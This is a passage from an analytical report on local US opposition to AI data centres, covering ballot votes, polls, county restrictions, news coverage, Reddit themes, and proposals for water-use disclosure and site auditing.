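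Miklian found that the side against data centres won between 60% and 88% of the vote, with a median of 77%. Of the 38 jurisdictions he could match to the 2024 presidential election, 29 had voted Republican and nine Democratic, and the results were similar in both groups. In Ohio, 80% voted for restriction in Trenton, where Donald Trump had won 77% of the two-party vote, and 82% did in Granville, where Kamala Harris had won 65%.

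Polls also find majorities against local data centres, though they disagree about the size:

- In a Gallup poll in early March, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area and 27% were in favour, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. Fewer people (53%) opposed a nuclear power plant.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports 61% opposed in June and July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March.
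- A survey of more than 3,200 adults for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 65% opposed.

Gallup's March figure is more than 20 points higher than Annenberg's from about the same time. Only about 2% of Gallup's respondents took neither side, so the gap probably comes partly from how easily each survey let people say they had no firm view.

Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState. Her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, and Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, have called for a pause, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). In an NBC exit poll cited in Whalen's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026), 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in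 their vote for Congress. In Ohio, 71% of respondents to a Bowling Green State University poll favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

### Restrictions in 445 counties

Councils and county boards have imposed far more restrictions than voters have. Miklian matched 2,191 data centre projects to an inventory of local rules and found 603 restrictions in 445 counties, about one county in seven. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026. That surge may partly reflect the timing of the systematic search for restrictions, which ran from May to July 2026. In the inventory, 234 of the 603 records are also flagged for further checking.

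Miklian found no recorded data centre project in 256 of these 445 counties, so most were not responding to a project of their own. Still, 27% of counties with a project adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of the others.

Counties that responded to a project usually did so quickly. Of the first restrictions within about two years of an announcement, 33 came in the first six months, nine in the next six, and twelve in the second year. An announcement raised the chance of a first restriction by 1.8 percentage points a month for the first six months, and by less than 0.5 points a month after that.

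Early restrictions may not reduce the share of projects that start construction. Builders had started work on 18 of the 110 projects (16%) in counties that acted within six months of the announcement, compared with 47% of the other 788. But developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so most had less than a year in which to break ground. After Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a 17-point reduction to a 2-point increase, so it includes no effect.

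Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 projects (22%), compared with 9% of the rest. In ten of the 24 cases, the recorded cancellation came before the restriction, so the restriction cannot have caused it. In six more, both fell in the same month. A project may fail because its financing collapses or the grid cannot supply it, while the same project prompts the council to write new rules.

Miklian's matching is also rough, because it links a project to any restriction in its county, although a city's moratorium does not apply outside the city and many moratoriums exempt projects already under review. Birmingham, Alabama, for example, paused new applications for data centres of 20 MW or more for 180 days but let two existing projects continue.

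Such exemptions may explain Miklian's oddest result. He expected early restrictions to stop the most projects where residents had already organised, but builders had started on 17 of 71 projects in those counties and on only one of 39 in counties with no recorded opposition before the vote. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something to organise against, but also exempts the project from a rule that covers only new applications. Alternatively, speculative projects may attract neither protesters nor builders, in which case the council's vote would have made little difference.

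### Local news and local protest

Miklian's figures support the claim that local news helps residents to take part, which is weaker than the suggestion in his abstract that it helps them to stop projects. In 60% of counties with at least three local news outlets, reporters had covered a project by the month it first appeared in his records, compared with 40% of counties with fewer. In 15 counties they had announced the date of a hearing, vote or public meeting, typically 12 days ahead, and residents turned up in 11 of those.

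By the month of the announcement, citizens had taken some action in 22 of 95 counties with news coverage and 9 of 96 without it. This comparison is weakened by the records, which are less likely to include protests that no journalist covered. More importantly, 11 of 82 counties with coverage restricted data centres in the next five months, almost the same as the 10 of 82 without it.

A controversial project can also attract reporters, protesters and a council vote without any of them causing the others. Miklian acknowledges that his comparisons show only associations. To show that news coverage stops projects, a researcher would need something that changed coverage without directly affecting the projects, such as a newspaper closing for unrelated reasons.

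### Reasons on Reddit and in a national poll

Koyama, a data scientist at an engineering firm, and two university researchers collected about 800 posts about data centres from the discussion site Reddit. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used an AI model to label each post as for, against or neutral, and then grouped the model's explanations of the 243 opposing posts by theme:

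| Theme of opposing posts | Share |
|---|---|
| Resource use and scarcity, mainly water and electricity | 43% |
| Community resistance and secrecy over approvals | 34% |
| Political opposition, including calls for a national pause | 13% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 8% |

The remaining posts fitted no theme. These are shares of posts, not people, and Reddit's users are not representative of towns near data centres. Some of the posts are about Canada. The labelling rules also favour the first theme, because the model had to count any post that expressed concern about water, electricity, costs or health as opposition. A resident who asked a worried question about water and then supported the project could therefore be counted as an opponent. The two largest themes are also not clearly separated, since their most distinctive words overlap.

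Many of the posts that attracted the most attention were about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on construction, and none were about water. People argued about power plants and cooling in the comments. One of the few supportive posts repeated Masley's comparison of the tax that data centres and golf courses in Arizona pay per gallon.

Gallup's follow-up survey in April asked people for their reasons in their own words. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*, about half of the opponents mentioned heavy use of resources, close to Reddit's 43%. But only 18% specifically mentioned water, and another 18% mentioned energy. Supporters most often mentioned economic benefits.

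Reddit posts may mention secrecy so often because many of them react to news about a particular approval, whereas Gallup asked about data centres in general. Electricity costs are a common concern in other sources. Jamil Davis, who canvassed voters in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time". In the February survey by White and colleagues, people also worried more about electricity costs than about water.

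### Figures that residents cannot check

A data centre's share of a town's water is its own use divided by the town's total. The total is usually public, but the figure for the data centre's use often comes from the company. If the company withholds it, outsiders cannot confirm that the share is small.

Developers and officials also tend to settle the main terms early. Miklian describes companies buying options on land and negotiating over infrastructure and tax incentives before residents know a project exists. At the hearing, officials may be defending commitments they have already made. Residents who then hear a reassuring figure have reason to wonder why it was secret, especially after cases like The Dalles. The city there sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use confidential and later had to release the figures.

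Even an open process can produce confusing figures. The developer of Project Cardinal, a 1,000-acre campus in Yorkville, Illinois, first projected that it would use 500,000 gallons of water a day. *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) traces how the projection fell to 310,000, rose to 350,000, and then fell to 42,500 by July 2026. The last and largest fall followed a switch to air-cooled equipment, so it may be genuine. The first figure did turn out to be a worst case, but the second was revised upward within weeks. The developer must now pay penalties if it uses more than 71,400 gallons on any day, which is a better safeguard for Yorkville than a forecast.

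Companies that keep their figures secret are not necessarily hiding alarming ones. Project Cardinal's latest forecast is low, and many data centres use little water. Secrecy also hurts companies with nothing to hide, because they cannot rebut an exaggerated figure with one they have not released.

### Disclosure rules

Gaps between federal, state and local rules have let data centre operators in California avoid publishing their actual water use, according to Becker (2026), in *Data centers are guzzling California's water. We have no idea how much*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a disclosure bill in 2025, and legislators tried again in 2026. Koyama and colleagues report that California has enacted a reporting law, AB 1577, and that Iowa has passed a water-reporting law, HF 2447. A bill in Michigan is pending. Illinois's POWER Act, which would have required the largest data centres to report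 their water use every quarter, failed to pass in 2026.

The European Union requires more disclosure. Under its revised Energy Efficiency Directive and rules adopted in 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use each year to a European database. Only national totals are published, and figures for individual sites stay confidential, so the data help researchers studying national use but are of little use to people who want to know about a nearby data centre. The EU also has an older voluntary scheme, the Code of Conduct, whose participants report energy data annually.

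Companies have also made voluntary promises. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would report water use by region, and Google said in June that it would do so annually for each data centre location. Koyama and colleagues point out that a regional total, a figure for one site and a company-wide average cannot be compared. They want a single report for each data centre covering its cooling system, water use and electricity use, because there is a trade-off between saving water and saving electricity.

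### Auditing each site

Sultana and Ahmed propose that independent auditors score every data centre each quarter from 0 to 100. Water would count for 25% of the score, energy efficiency, carbon, and local disclosure and impact for 20% each, and compliance with regulations for 15%. The weight on water would rise in places where it is scarce, so two sites with identical equipment could score differently. Any unresolved major violation would cap the score at 40. Without the cap, a site that scored 90 in the other four categories and zero in compliance would get 76.5.

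They also grade the evidence behind each figure:

| Level | Evidence available | Example for water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing public | |
| 1 | The operator's own projection | Yorkville's early figures |
| 2 | A limit with penalties but no independent meter | Yorkville now |
| 3 | A utility's meter, with totals unpublished | Meta's data centre in DeKalb, Illinois |
| 4 | Direct access to meter data for an independent auditor | None of the three sites studied |

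This scale is the most useful part of the proposal because it distinguishes low figures from reliable ones. The composite score is less convincing because the researchers chose its weights themselves, and a single number can hide the trade-off between water and electricity that a community may want to discuss. The water measures do not list peak-day demand, so a site that strains the pumps on the hottest afternoon could score well unless its permit sets a daily limit. The audit also omits water used at power plants.

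Sultana and Ahmed could not calculate a verified score for any of the three Illinois sites they examined, because the public records contained too little information. DeKalb came closest. The city limits Meta to 200,000 gallons a day and reads the meter itself, so officials can tell whether the company keeps to the limit, but residents cannot see the readings.

### Bad numbers or refused consent

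Masley argues that much of the worry about data centres' water use rests on bad numbers, such as the figure of a bottle of water per email. If so, many of these voters were misled, and some evidence is consistent with this. Resource use is the most common theme on Reddit and in Gallup's survey. Most counties with restrictions had no recorded project, so their residents must have formed their views largely from news about other places. Annenberg found that opposition rose 12 points in four months, much faster than conditions in most towns could have changed.

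But correcting the water figures could change only some minds. If 71% of Americans oppose a local data centre and 18% of those mention water, then about 13% of all adults are opponents who mention water. Even if all of them became supporters, 58% would still be opposed. If everyone who mentioned any use of resources became a supporter too, opposition would fall to about 35%. These are rough limits, since they combine two surveys and people who give one reason may have others. Some worries about water are also justified, as the official warning about Google's full demand in Botetourt County shows.

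A voter could accept all of Masley's national figures and still vote no, because the tax revenue might not seem worth the construction, noise and new power lines, especially where the council has cut the taxes. Several measures directly addressed the terms of such deals. Perry, Ohio, now requires developers who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees, and Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a public vote if a data centre on one particular site would cost more than $450 million. Mahoney links the votes to a long-standing demand by Black environmental activists for "a meaningful say" in whether polluting facilities come to their communities.

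National water-use percentages don't show whether residents have agreed to a project, or whether they should have to agree to it. Masley himself advises towns to weigh a data centre as they would a factory, which leaves them free to refuse it.

The argument from consent has limits too. A majority can overrule a neighbour who wanted to sell a farm, and people elsewhere who would have gained from the data centre's services have no vote. Miklian adds that a refusal affects other places when the developer looks for another site. If towns with active campaigners and several newspapers keep refusing, data centres may go to places where residents hear about them later. Harwood's voters also turned down a formal right to more information, so not every electorate puts procedure first.

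Local disputes offer some evidence that opposition can continue when the water figures improve. An accurate comparison with golf courses did not win over Tucson's residents in the dispute over Project Blue, and some residents of Cerrillos still oppose Google's data centre after its switch to air cooling. But the people in both cases were already campaigning and had other objections.

An experiment could separate the two explanations better. Researchers could give some residents an accurate estimate of a proposed data centre's water use, promise others public metering or a binding vote, and compare both groups' support with that of residents who received neither. Koyama and colleagues leave it to future studies to examine whether transparency changes people's views. Researchers would first need accurate water-use figures for the site, and many operators have not published theirs.
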